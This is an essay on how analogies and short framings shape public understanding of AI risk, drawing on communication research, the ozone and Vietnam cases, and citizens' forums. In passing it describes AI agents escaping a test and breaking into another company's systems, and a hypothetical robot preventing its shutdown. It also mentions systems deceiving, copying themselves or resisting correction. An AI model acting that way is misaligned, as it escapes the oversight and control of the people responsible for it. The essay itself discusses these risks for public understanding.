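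Agreement with a statement also can't show whether people have learned a correct explanation. In one of the examples FrameWorks Institute offers campaigners, health insurers' software labels patients who have spent little on care as high-risk and denies them treatment. In the best-known real case, described by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues in *Science* in 2019, the software instead took low spending as a sign that patients needed little care, so it gave Black patients lower risk scores than equally sick white patients and offered them less extra help. If the institute's example refers to this case, someone who learned it would have the mechanism backwards, but would still count as better informed because she would agree that biased AI harms Black patients.

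### What should count as understanding?

The hardest question about the project is who decides which beliefs are misconceptions. FrameWorks Institute counted it as progress when people stopped thinking of AI as autonomous. In the focus groups and interviews, some participants first argued that AI thinks for itself and could one day take over. After reading that it has no consciousness they were, in the institute's words, "seemingly reassured". The guide presents this as a move from dystopian worries to a technology that people can control. The toolkit goes further and lists "techno-dystopia", the story that AI is an autonomous force threatening humanity, as one of two unproductive storylines. (The other is that AI is inevitable progress.)

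Researchers who worry about loss of control would say that the reassured participants had become less accurate, because the argument for worrying doesn't depend on consciousness. Stuart Russell, for example, has long maintained that a system's competence at pursuing its objective matters, not whether it is aware of anything. A chess program beats people without feeling anything. If that is right, the participants accepted a reasonable premise, that AI isn't conscious, and drew a conclusion that doesn't follow from it.

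The two sides would agree on some things. The table compares the institute's scoring of five survey statements with what a researcher worried about loss of control would probably say about them.

| Statement | The institute's scoring | A researcher worried about loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| AI can feel emotions just like humans | Misconception | Probably agrees that it is false, but thinks it has little to do with the danger |
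| AI can develop a consciousness | Misconception | Unsettled, and not needed for the danger |
| AI can do everything that humans can do | Misconception | False now, but might become true |
| AI doesn't need humans to help it function | Misconception | False now, since people run the data centres, but a system can act for hours with nobody approving each step |
| Humans are involved in all aspects of AI | Correct | True of design and testing, but nobody chooses everything a system learns |

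The FrameWorks Institute has good reasons for its position. People who think of AI as an unstoppable force may conclude that regulating it is pointless, and may forget that companies decide what to build and whom to sell it to. Someone waiting for a robot uprising can easily miss the software that already helps decide whether a family keeps its child. And people who fear a takeover because of a film don't understand loss of control either. The institute set out to explain AI's effects on society, not every risk, and it wrote its toolkit for "progressive movements", which have their own priorities.

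But a campaigner's reason for wanting people to believe something isn't evidence that it is true. Experts disagree about whether people could lose control of AI, so a participant who leaves a focus group thinking that a takeover has been ruled out, or that one is certain, is mistaken. The surveys included no question about takeover, so the evidence that fears of it subsided comes from the interviews and focus groups. These involved at most 136 people, not all of whom had raised the subject.

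The break-in at Hugging Face shows how both accounts can be partly right. People at OpenAI built the agents, designed the test and failed to secure it, so the company was responsible, as the institute would emphasise. But nobody at OpenAI decided that the agents should attack another company. The toolkit's line that AI "reflects the choices humans make" describes the company's role but omits that nobody chose the attack.

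Campaigners could correct the film version of AI risk without implying that the danger is imaginary. A message might say that AI systems aren't conscious as far as anyone knows, that they can still do harmful things their makers never intended, and that companies are responsible for releasing systems they can't control. This would give people a reason to want regulation. The FrameWorks Institute could have tested whether it would also prevent fatalism.

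The toolkit also includes advice for campaigners to avoid metaphors in which AI "thinks", "decides" or "knows". Avoiding them may be good for accuracy, but it looks less promising as a way to change opinions, since such wording made no clear difference to most opinions in the experiment by Hou and colleagues.

### Several analogies that correct one another

A speaker with room for only one comparison can warn listeners where it fails. In *Multiple Analogies for Complex Concepts*, Spiro, Feltovich and colleagues (1988) doubt that such warnings work. They questioned medical students about the heart, blood and muscles, and found that students tended to keep the first simple analogy and forget the corrections, even when teachers and textbooks had explained its limits clearly.

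Many students learn about blood flow by comparing blood vessels to household pipes. They know that vessels stretch and pipes don't, but they still reason as if blood moved through rigid pipes, where the difficulty of pushing water depends mostly on the pipe's width. They overlook the effort of speeding up the blood at every heartbeat, because the water in a house arrives at constant pressure. So a listener who hears AI compared to nuclear weapons can know that AI isn't made of plutonium and still reason about treaties as if it were.

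Analogies can also mislead people about causes. A heart grows because it is failing, but medical students often compare a failing heart to a baggy, overstretched balloon and conclude that stretching caused the failure. The comparison describes the heart's size correctly but doesn't explain why it fails. When a comparison only describes what something looks like, people invent an explanation, as listeners do when they hear "Terminator" and decide that the machines must hate people.

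Spiro and colleagues propose adding a second analogy to correct what the first gets wrong. For example, teachers often compare the force-producing parts of a muscle fibre to a rowing crew. This shows many small arms pulling, but it suggests that they all pull in the same direction and in unison.

- Two crews facing each other and rowing towards the middle show that a muscle pulls inwards from both ends.
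- A turnbuckle, a threaded sleeve that draws two rods together, shows that the arms are attached to something and that a muscle can shorten only so far.
- A woven finger trap, which tightens as someone pulls on it, shows that it can stretch only so far.
- A cox who calls out the numbers of particular rowers shows that the arms don't all work at once.

Students remember all these analogies but use only the one that suits the question. When asked about a stretched muscle, they think of the finger trap rather than the turnbuckle.

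The same approach could work for AI. A speaker might say that AI is like nuclear weapons because rivals are racing to build something dangerous, like a music file because anyone who has it can copy it, and like electricity because almost every industry can use it. That takes about 35 words, and each comparison adds something the previous one lacks. A listener who remembers the music file won't expect inspectors to count copies of a model as they count warheads.

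The evidence for this method is thin. Spiro and colleagues had not finished formal tests when they wrote, and relied on informal use. Their students also had to understand muscles to become doctors. A radio audience has no such reason to remember which comparison answers which question, and people who retell the message may pass on only one of the three, most likely the bomb. Several analogies therefore seem better suited to an article or a lesson than to a message meant to be retold.

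### Feeling informed

A comparison can also make people feel that they understand something when they don't. *Reading an Analogy Can Cause the Illusion of Comprehension* (Wiley and Jaeger, 2015) found that analogies and graphs could make 11- and 12-year-olds worse at judging how much they had learned about climate change. Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley, in *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, report that the earlier study found no general rise in confidence, and that pupils were overconfident mostly because they learned less when they had the analogy. This is a narrower result than the claim that analogies raise confidence more than comprehension, which people sometimes cite the 2015 paper's title to prove.

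Griffin and colleagues then tested analogies as textbooks usually present them, without explaining how the two things being compared correspond. Their first experiment used 37 statements from a geology textbook, each one or two sentences long. About half of the 61 students read the statements with an analogy added, such as that magma rises through denser rock "like oil rises above vinegar in salad dressing", and the rest read them without one. All the students rated how likely they were to understand a short text about each idea, on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 3.45 with analogies and 2.96 without. Adding an analogy did not lower the rating for any of the 37 statements, even though it made them longer and more complicated.

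For the second experiment, the researchers put the same sentences back into six texts of about 1,000 words. Another 54 students read these, predicted their scores on a five-question test of inferences about each topic, and took the tests. This time the analogies made no difference to the predictions. They didn't improve the scores either, and on two of the six topics students who had read the analogies seemed to do worse, though those differences were of borderline significance. With or without analogies, students overestimated their scores by about 1.2 questions out of five.

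A bare analogy raised readers' confidence in their understanding when it appeared in a sentence or two, but not when it appeared in a long text that explained the subject. This is a problem for public debate about AI, since most people come across a comparison in a headline, with no explanation after it. Someone who feels she understands AI because it is "like electricity" has less reason to read on. The first experiment didn't test whether understanding rose along with confidence. All the readers were introductory psychology students learning geology, so the effect may be larger or smaller for AI.

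It also casts doubt on one of the FrameWorks figures. The 21% of people in the pilot who said their understanding had changed were judging their own understanding after reading a sentence, and such judgments can easily be wrong.

Analogies can work better when someone explains them in detail. *Effects of instructional analogies*, by Wiley, Griffin and colleagues, summarizes related research on geology teaching in which simple analogies inflated people's judgments of how much they had understood without improving their understanding. Elaborating the analogies with images improved both their understanding and their judgments of it. Even textbooks usually lack such help. Griffin and colleagues cite a count of 874 analogies in geology teaching materials, 81% of which came with no explanation of which parts matched.

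Asking people to explain something can also show them that they understand it less well than they thought. In studies from 2002, Rozenblit and Keil found that people lowered their ratings of how well they understood everyday devices, such as sewing machines and toilets, after trying to write down how the devices worked. Part of the drop may come from how people read the first question. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz found that people's ratings were more accurate when they were told to think about the physical mechanism rather than what the object does. An interviewer could ask a politician who says "AI is like nuclear weapons" to describe, step by step, how AI would cause a catastrophe. But the benefit may not last. Griffin and colleagues point out that people's confidence in the 2002 studies rose again after they read an expert's explanation, and that readers usually understand such explanations less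 well than they think.

### Admitting uncertainty

Campaigners may leave out doubts for fear that people will stop trusting them. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested whether admitting uncertainty reduces trust in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). They ran four experiments and a test on the BBC News website, using short news texts on subjects including climate change and immigration. Some versions gave a range around a figure or said in words that it was uncertain. Giving a numerical range had only a minor effect on trust. People's existing views affected how much they trusted the facts, but not how they reacted to the uncertainty, which is encouraging for a subject as disputed as AI.

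Other results are more mixed. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of earlier research, describes studies in which giving a range made officials seem honest and competent to 25–49% of people, but dishonest and incompetent to 8–20%. The more recent paper *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a covid experiment in which people trusted scientists less after seeing a range of expected deaths instead of a single number. It also cites work in which cautious words such as "estimated" or "around" had no effect on trust.

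Most of this research is about measured or forecast figures, such as unemployment. The chance of losing control of AI is uncertain in a different way, because experts don't agree even roughly on the number or on how to estimate it. Still, the results suggest that a speaker who adds a short caveat such as "researchers disagree about this" will lose at most a little trust.

### One claim at three lengths

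Here is the same claim about loss of control in 5, 25 and 120 words.

> AI could escape human control.

> Companies train AI agents to act alone. An agent that learns the wrong goal could resist correction, and people might be unable to stop it.

> Companies train AI systems partly by rewarding results, and nobody chooses everything a system learns, so it may learn a goal its makers did not intend. The system need not be conscious or hostile. People who tried to correct it would get in the way of that goal, so a capable system might deceive them, copy itself or resist. Some systems have already escaped from tests and broken into another company's computers, but people stopped them. Researchers disagree about whether people could control much more capable systems and how likely a disaster is. Companies and governments can test systems before release, let outside experts inspect them, and delay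 those that nobody can reliably control.

| Length | What it drops | What a reader could wrongly conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | How it would happen, which systems, how likely it is, and what anyone can do | A robot will break out of a building, AI wants to be free, or today's chatbots are about to take over |
| 25 words | Why a system would learn the wrong goal, that it needn't be conscious, that experts disagree, and the remedies | Someone gave the agent a bad instruction, so clearer instructions would solve the problem, or experts agree that this will happen |
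| 120 words | The evidence on each side, how good the tests are, and every other risk from AI | Researchers are evenly divided, the systems that escaped had lasting goals of their own, or a test would catch a system that deceives people |

The five-word version is true because it uses the word "could", but it includes no mechanism, so readers have to supply one from films. The 25-word version includes a mechanism, most of which depends on the word "learns". If someone retells it without that word, as "an AI with the wrong goal", listeners may think of King Midas and careless wishes, as many readers did with the paperclip maximiser.

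A speaker could add "It need not be conscious or hostile", which rules out two conclusions that the FrameWorks participants and many filmgoers have drawn, that AI must be conscious to be dangerous and that dangerous AI must hate people. The speaker could also add "Researchers disagree about how likely this is". With both sentences, the message is still under 40 words, short enough for a caption or the opening of a news report.

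An analogy could help explain how an AI system learns a goal nobody gave it, which is the step readers are most likely to get wrong. For example, a school that rewards high marks may teach some pupils to cheat, though no teacher wants that. This explains the mechanism better than a comparison with nuclear weapons, because a bomb doesn't learn. But the school analogy can also mislead. Pupils know they are cheating, and a teacher can expel them, so readers may assume that AI systems intend to do wrong or that switching one off will always be easy.

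The longest version takes less than a minute to read aloud, so it fits in a radio interview even if it doesn't fit in a headline. To test whether it improves understanding, researchers could ask readers whether clearer instructions would remove the danger, whether experts agree about it, and whether a criminal using AI to steal money is an example of it. They should ask again some weeks later, in case the understanding fades. Asking whether readers agree that "AI could escape human control" would be a poor test, since all three versions say so.

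## Do shared comparisons make public debate better or worse?

Most experiments on metaphors last an hour or less, but a popular comparison can stay in public debate for decades. Two earlier comparisons are old enough to judge. From the 1970s, people pictured the ozone layer as a damaged shield, and in 1965 American officials compared Vietnam to Korea. Governments later dealt with ozone loss, and the United States lost the Vietnam War. But a good outcome doesn't prove the debate before it was good. The four tests of a debate are whether people ended up with accurate beliefs, could tell risks and remedies apart, gave reasons and corrected errors.

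### The ozone shield

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once put in spray cans, refrigerators and air conditioners. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere, release chlorine and destroy the ozone that protects people from ultraviolet light. The chemistry is difficult and nobody can see the damage. Yet Americans soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half, according to *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (Sunstein, 2007). In 1987, governments agreed in Montreal to limit CFCs, and within twenty years global emissions of ozone-depleting chemicals had fallen by over 95%.

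In *Knowledge, ignorance and the popular culture*, the sociologist Sheldon Ungar (2000) asks why the public gained some understanding of ozone loss but not of climate change. He assumes that most people know little science, and argues that the growth of specialised knowledge makes people more ignorant overall. Ozone was an exception because it came with "bridging metaphors", familiar images from popular culture. Vice's *Finding the Right Metaphor for Apocalypse* describes the main one, which compared the ozone layer to the shields around a spaceship like *Star Trek*'s Enterprise. Viewers already knew that when the shields fail, enemy fire gets through.

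Comparing the ozone layer to a shield gives people a connected chain of causes, which Gentner's theory says they prefer to carry over. CFCs weaken the shield, the sun's rays get in, and people get skin cancer. The danger was personal, and anyone could respond by not buying spray cans. Ungar calls such a problem a "hot crisis" and argues that climate change lacked both such a metaphor and the sense of immediate danger.

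Sunstein's case rests largely on comparing two problems. He lists seven similarities between them, including long-lived gases and the need for many countries to act, but they differed in how much a solution would cost. Giving up spray cans was easy, and Sunstein thinks this explains the change in shopping habits as much as the vivid image does. He attributes American support for the treaty mainly to a comparison of costs and benefits. Government studies predicted more than five million extra deaths from skin cancer by 2165, and the benefits of preventing them far outweighed the cost of controls. The United States would have gained even by acting alone.

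Industry also had reasons to cooperate. In 1980, DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, patented a process for making the leading substitute, according to Pielke's *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg*. *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) says that DuPont and the British firm ICI helped shape governments' negotiating positions. A reader's comment on Pielke's essay quotes a former Dutch environment minister who said in 1988 that only 38 companies made CFCs and they would all fit in one room. The most advanced AI also comes from a few companies, but they have no harmless substitute to sell instead.

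Pielke doubts that public pressure mattered much. In a US poll from the winter of 1987–88, ozone loss ranked 14th of 28 environmental problems, and fewer than half of Americans expressed serious concern about it. The poll is strong evidence against the idea that a good metaphor leads to a treaty by frightening voters, but weaker evidence against Ungar's main claim, that the metaphor helped people understand the problem. Sunstein's report that most European publics were relatively indifferent to ozone loss is a bigger difficulty for Ungar, because Europeans could have pictured a broken shield as easily as Americans did.

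The ozone "hole" came too late to explain the fall in aerosol sales, because British scientists first reported the sharp loss of ozone over Antarctica in 1985. Its influence on the treaty is disputed. Benedick (2005), who led the American negotiators, told the US Senate that during the talks most scientists regarded the hole as an anomaly. He notes elsewhere that proof that CFCs helped cause it came in March 1988, six months after governments had signed. But a leading NASA scientist showed delegates satellite pictures of the hole, coloured to make the thin region stand out. One delegate compared this to evidence that a judge strikes from the record after the jury has heard it.

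The picture of an ozone hole also stayed in people's minds and became mixed up with climate change. Skeptical Science's *75% of Americans want to see climate change taught in schools* describes a study in which 73% of Americans thought that the ozone hole contributes at least a little to climate change. In Spain, 59% agreed in 2000 that climate change is a consequence of the hole, and 71.1% did in 2013, according to *Is there a hole in the ozone layer of your climate change?*. Different organisations ran the Spanish surveys, so the exact rise is uncertain, but there is no sign that the mistake was fading. The article suggests that people used the problem they already knew to explain the new one, reasoning that the hole lets in sunlight, which heats the planet.

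Someone who believes this may think that avoiding spray cans will stop global warming. So the shield comparison gave reasons and explained ozone loss well, but later made it harder for people to tell ozone loss and global warming, and their remedies, apart. NOAA's *Heat Trapping Blanket Reframe Card* (2023), from the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, tries to correct the error with another comparison, in which carbon dioxide surrounds the earth like a blanket and burning coal and gas thickens it. This matches the mechanism well, but NOAA was still recommending the correction 36 years after the Montreal treaty.

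### Korea, Munich and Vietnam

In 1965, President Lyndon Johnson had to decide whether American troops should fight for South Vietnam against communist forces backed by the North. Yuen Foong Khong's *Analogies at War* (1992) examines three historical analogies that Johnson's officials used.

| Past event | What it seemed to teach in 1965 |
|---|---|
| Munich, 1938: Britain and France let Hitler take part of Czechoslovakia | Giving way now leads to a bigger war later |
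| Korea, 1950–53: American-led troops saved the South, but China joined the war when they advanced far into the North | Troops can save South Vietnam, but attacking the North too hard could bring in China |
| Dien Bien Phu, 1954: Vietnamese forces defeated the French army | A Western army will probably lose |

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* summarises what Khong calls analogical explanation, in which people use history to understand a new situation, evaluate it and predict the results of their actions. Khong divides this into six tasks. Officials use an analogy to judge what kind of situation they face, what is at stake and what to do about it. They also use it to judge how likely each option is to succeed, whether it is morally right and how dangerous it is.

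Khong tested whether analogies influenced the decision by working out which options each one supported and comparing them with what Johnson chose. Munich offered a reason to fight but little guidance on how. Korea matched the choice more closely, because Johnson sent a large ground force and increased the bombing gradually but did not invade the North. Khong then traced the analogies through declassified memos and records of meetings, and interviewed former officials. A politician may mention Munich in a speech just to win support for a decision, but has less reason to do so in a secret memo.

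Officials had heard the objections. In October 1964, George Ball, the second most senior official at the State Department, wrote a long memo arguing that South Vietnam was not Korea. The United Nations had authorised the defence of South Korea, and dozens of countries had supported it. South Korea had a stable government and people willing to fight, whereas the South Vietnamese were exhausted after twenty years of war. North Korea had invaded with an army, which is easier to repel than a guerrilla movement.

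In June 1965, the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote a memo concluding that the French defeat in Vietnam wasn't a useful analogy, partly because France had been fighting to keep a colony. So officials scrutinised the analogy that warned against the war and kept the one that supported it. Khong explains this with psychological research on memory, which found that people pick a past case because it looks similar on the surface, then interpret new information to fit it.

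This clearly fails the fourth test, because Ball had identified most of the errors nine months before Johnson committed the troops. It also shows that the problem affects advisers with time, staff and secret intelligence, as Johnson's had, and not only inattentive voters.

Critics doubt that the analogies had much influence on decisions. Fredrik Logevall argues in *Choosing War* (1999) that Johnson and his advisers were more pessimistic than they admitted, and that they fought largely to protect their own credibility. Andrew Taylor and John Rourke studied the debate in Congress before the 1991 Gulf War and concluded that members mostly used analogies to justify positions they already held. The private documents Khong cites are good evidence that analogies aren't only for speeches, but officials also try to persuade each other in private. And a cautious president might have worried about China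 even without the Korean analogy.

The comparison with Korea probably influenced how the United States fought in Vietnam more than whether it fought. It could also have supported staying out, and an essay on AI metaphors published by the Rockefeller Foundation describes "more like Korea" as a warning about a quagmire. Some American generals had drawn that lesson, but in Khong's account the comparison mainly encouraged intervention. As with the Terminator, people could draw different lessons from the same name.

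### When people argue about the analogy instead

Disputes about AI can turn into disputes about whatever someone has compared it to. In one long-running example, writers who worry about losing control of AI compare training to evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, yet people invented contraception. These writers take this as a sign that training an AI system for one goal can produce a system with another. Nate Soares, who works on AI risk, defended the premise about humans in a 2022 post called *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*.

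The following year, Jacob Cannell replied in *Evolution Solved Alignment* that humans are a huge success by evolution's standard because there are eight billion of us. Readers then had to decide whether population size is the right measure of evolution's success, a question they could settle without learning anything about how companies train AI.

Quintin Pope made a more useful objection in 2023. He argued that evolution could influence people's values only indirectly, through their genes, whereas developers adjust an AI model directly as they train it. This claim about AI training would matter even to someone who had never heard the comparison with evolution. Ball's memo was useful in the same way, because most of the differences he listed were facts about Vietnam.

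An argument over an analogy harms debate when it is about the thing AI is being compared to, but it can help when it brings out facts about AI. Nobody seems to have measured which happens more often. Researchers could sample online discussions, some that open with an analogy and some that don't, and count how many replies in each group make a claim about AI.

### When a bad analogy discredits a good argument

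In September 2019, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, published *Don't Fear the Terminator*. They argued that animals evolved an urge to survive and dominate, and that AI systems have no such urge because they didn't evolve. This is a good reply to *The Terminator*, but a reader could easily take it as a reply to everyone who worries about losing control of AI.

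Stuart Russell answered on Facebook with an imaginary robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If someone might switch the robot off and it can prevent this, doing so makes the coffee more likely to arrive. The robot doesn't need hatred or a survival instinct to act this way. LeCun replied that engineers would have to be rather incompetent not to build in a way of correcting such behaviour. By then they were arguing about whether engineers can correct a capable system in time, which matters far more than whether the system resembles a film villain.

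That exchange went well because Russell was there to distinguish his argument from the Terminator. Most people who read a headline telling them not to fear the Terminator never see a reply. They mistakenly assume that a conclusion is false because one argument for it was bad.

Experiments on other subjects suggest that the harm is real. In *When good evidence goes bad* (2011), Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman found that people could judge a prediction less likely after seeing weak evidence for it than after seeing none. Some writers on AI also fear "idea inoculation", a term based on William McGuire's experiments in the 1960s. McGuire found that people resisted an attack on a belief better if they had already seen weaker attacks and the answers to them. But he tested beliefs that almost everyone held, such as the value of brushing one's teeth, and few people have such settled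 beliefs about AI. None of these experiments tested how refuting an analogy affects views about AI.

Vietnam also suggests a limit to this harm. Ball's objections to the Korean analogy didn't make his colleagues abandon the war. People committed to a conclusion may ignore a refutation, while those with no settled view give up the conclusion too easily. If so, refuting a weak analogy for AI risk would mostly affect undecided people.

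### A way into the debate

The main argument for shared comparisons is that they let people join the debate who otherwise couldn't. The truck driver in the AP-NORC poll used *Terminator* to talk about dangers he couldn't otherwise picture and might not have mentioned without it. A shared reference also gives people with different backgrounds something to discuss together, even if one thinks of the arms race and another of the treaties.

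The fall in aerosol sales shows that people can act on a problem whose science they barely understand, but it doesn't show how many would have acted without the shield metaphor. When 510 people read about the greenhouse effect, carbon footprints and greenwashing, some metaphors made the text seem slightly clearer, but none improved readers' understanding. Feeling able to follow a subject may be enough to draw someone into a conversation about it. To test this, researchers would have to count who speaks, asks a question or turns up to a meeting after hearing a comparison.

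Comparisons may also help proposals that sound extreme get taken seriously. In March 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky called in *Time* for an international ban on large AI training runs and said that countries should be willing to enforce it by bombing data centres. When a reporter raised his warning at a White House briefing the next day, people in the room laughed. Less than two months later, OpenAI's leaders proposed international inspections modelled on the IAEA's, and the UN secretary-general soon backed the idea.

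Their proposal had a respectable precedent, which probably helped. But it was also much milder, it came from the heads of a famous company, and public alarm about AI was growing at the time, so we don't know how much the comparison contributed. Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg (2022) tested a different way extreme positions might help moderate ones. In their experiments, people supported a movement's moderate faction more when another faction used radical tactics, but radical demands alone didn't have this effect.

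Getting an issue onto the agenda helps campaigners, but it improves debate only if people then give reasons for their views. In an example from the Rockefeller Foundation's essay, "an FDA for AI", after the US drug regulator, suggests that officials should approve AI systems before release. "An MPAA for AI", after the film industry body behind American age ratings, suggests that companies should regulate themselves. Both phrases put regulation on the agenda, but supporters of one could easily think they agree with supporters of the other.

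### What people do with more time

Some forums overcome the shortage of attention by paying people to spend days on a subject. In a deliberative poll, a method designed by political scientist James Fishkin, a random sample of the public answers a survey, reads balanced briefings, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and then answers the same survey again.

Opinions can change a lot. In polls for Texas electricity companies between 1996 and 1998, the share of participants willing to pay more for renewable energy rose from 52% to 84%. In 2019, 526 American voters spent a long weekend discussing national issues, and support among the Republicans for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying to live in the United States fell from 79% to 40%. In the later crime experiments, changing "beast" to "virus" moved opinion by only about five to seven points.

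Public forums on AI suggest that people who have time to discuss it make distinctions that a short comparison hides. Sabine van der Veer, Lisa Riste and colleagues (2021) report on two citizens' juries in Coventry and Manchester, each with 18 members who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They favoured accuracy for diagnosing strokes and matching kidney transplants, but thought explanations at least as important as accuracy for recruitment and criminal justice. A comparison such as "AI is a black box" would raise the same worry in all four cases.

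In October 2023, Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and the technology company Meta held online discussions about AI chatbots with 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. Majorities accepted chatbots that behave like people, as long as users know they are talking to AI. A condition like that is hard to express in a comparison.

Neither forum tested how analogies affect people who have time to question them. A juror who hears that AI is like nuclear weapons can ask how the two are alike, and an expert has to answer. This should make a weak comparison less harmful, though Johnson's advisers could also question their analogies and many of them kept them. It may matter more that a jury's organisers have no position to defend and invite witnesses who disagree. But organisers still choose the briefings and the questions, and Meta had an interest in what people said about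 chatbots.

Forums also reach very few people. Politicians can get better advice from participants than from a poll, but participants still have to be brief when they tell their neighbours about the forum.

### Being effective and being honest

The climate scientist Stephen Schneider described the resulting dilemma in an interview with *Discover* magazine in October 1989. He said scientists have a duty to tell the whole truth, including all the doubts and caveats, but they also want to prevent a disaster, which takes public support and therefore media coverage. This pushes them to offer frightening scenarios and dramatic, simplified statements, and to say little about their doubts. He called this a "double ethical bind" and said each scientist has to find the right balance between being effective and being honest, adding, "I hope that means being both."

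Critics often left out that sentence, and Schneider's words became notorious as a result, though he had meant them to explain the danger of leaving out caveats. The *Detroit News* omitted this caveat in an editorial that November, which made him seem to recommend dishonesty. In 1996, the economist Julian Simon went further in a newsletter for physicists and attributed to Schneider advice he had never given, that scientists should consider "stretching the truth".

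One argument for deliberate simplification is that if people who understand AI refuse to use short comparisons, the public will hear only those of people with fewer scruples. More radically, the philosopher Stephen John (2018) argues that complete openness can destroy trust that scientists deserve, because many people have a false idea of how science works. For example, someone who believes that real experts always agree may take an honest account of scientists' disagreements as proof that the scientists know nothing.

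The argument against simplifying without saying so is that listeners can't consent to a simplification they don't know about. A speaker who hides a doubt because it might change listeners' minds has made the decision for them. Robert Keohane, Melissa Lane and Michael Oppenheimer (2014) propose five principles for communicating science: honesty, precision, relevance to the audience, openness about how scientists reached their conclusions, and a clear statement of the uncertainty. They accept that these can conflict, since a precise statement may be useless to people who can't follow it.

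Leaving something out is not always deceptive. It helps to ask whether a listener who later learned what was missing would feel misled. She probably wouldn't mind that "AI is like nuclear weapons because rivals are racing to build it" leaves out how chips work. But she might well feel misled if the speaker used the comparison to promise that inspections would work, knowing that inspectors can't track copied files. Similarly, campaigners may talk about jobs because warnings about extinction poll badly. Everything they say about jobs may be true, but their supporters could reasonably object if they later learned what the campaign was for.

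Scientists may also find it easier to be both honest and effective than Schneider feared. Van der Bles and colleagues found that giving a numerical range around a figure reduced trust only slightly, and a statement as short as "researchers disagree about how likely this is" can convey uncertainty. Schneider's solution was to use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty. He liked to compare climate policy to insurance, since people insure their houses without expecting a fire. He also proposed backing up each short statement with longer articles and books.
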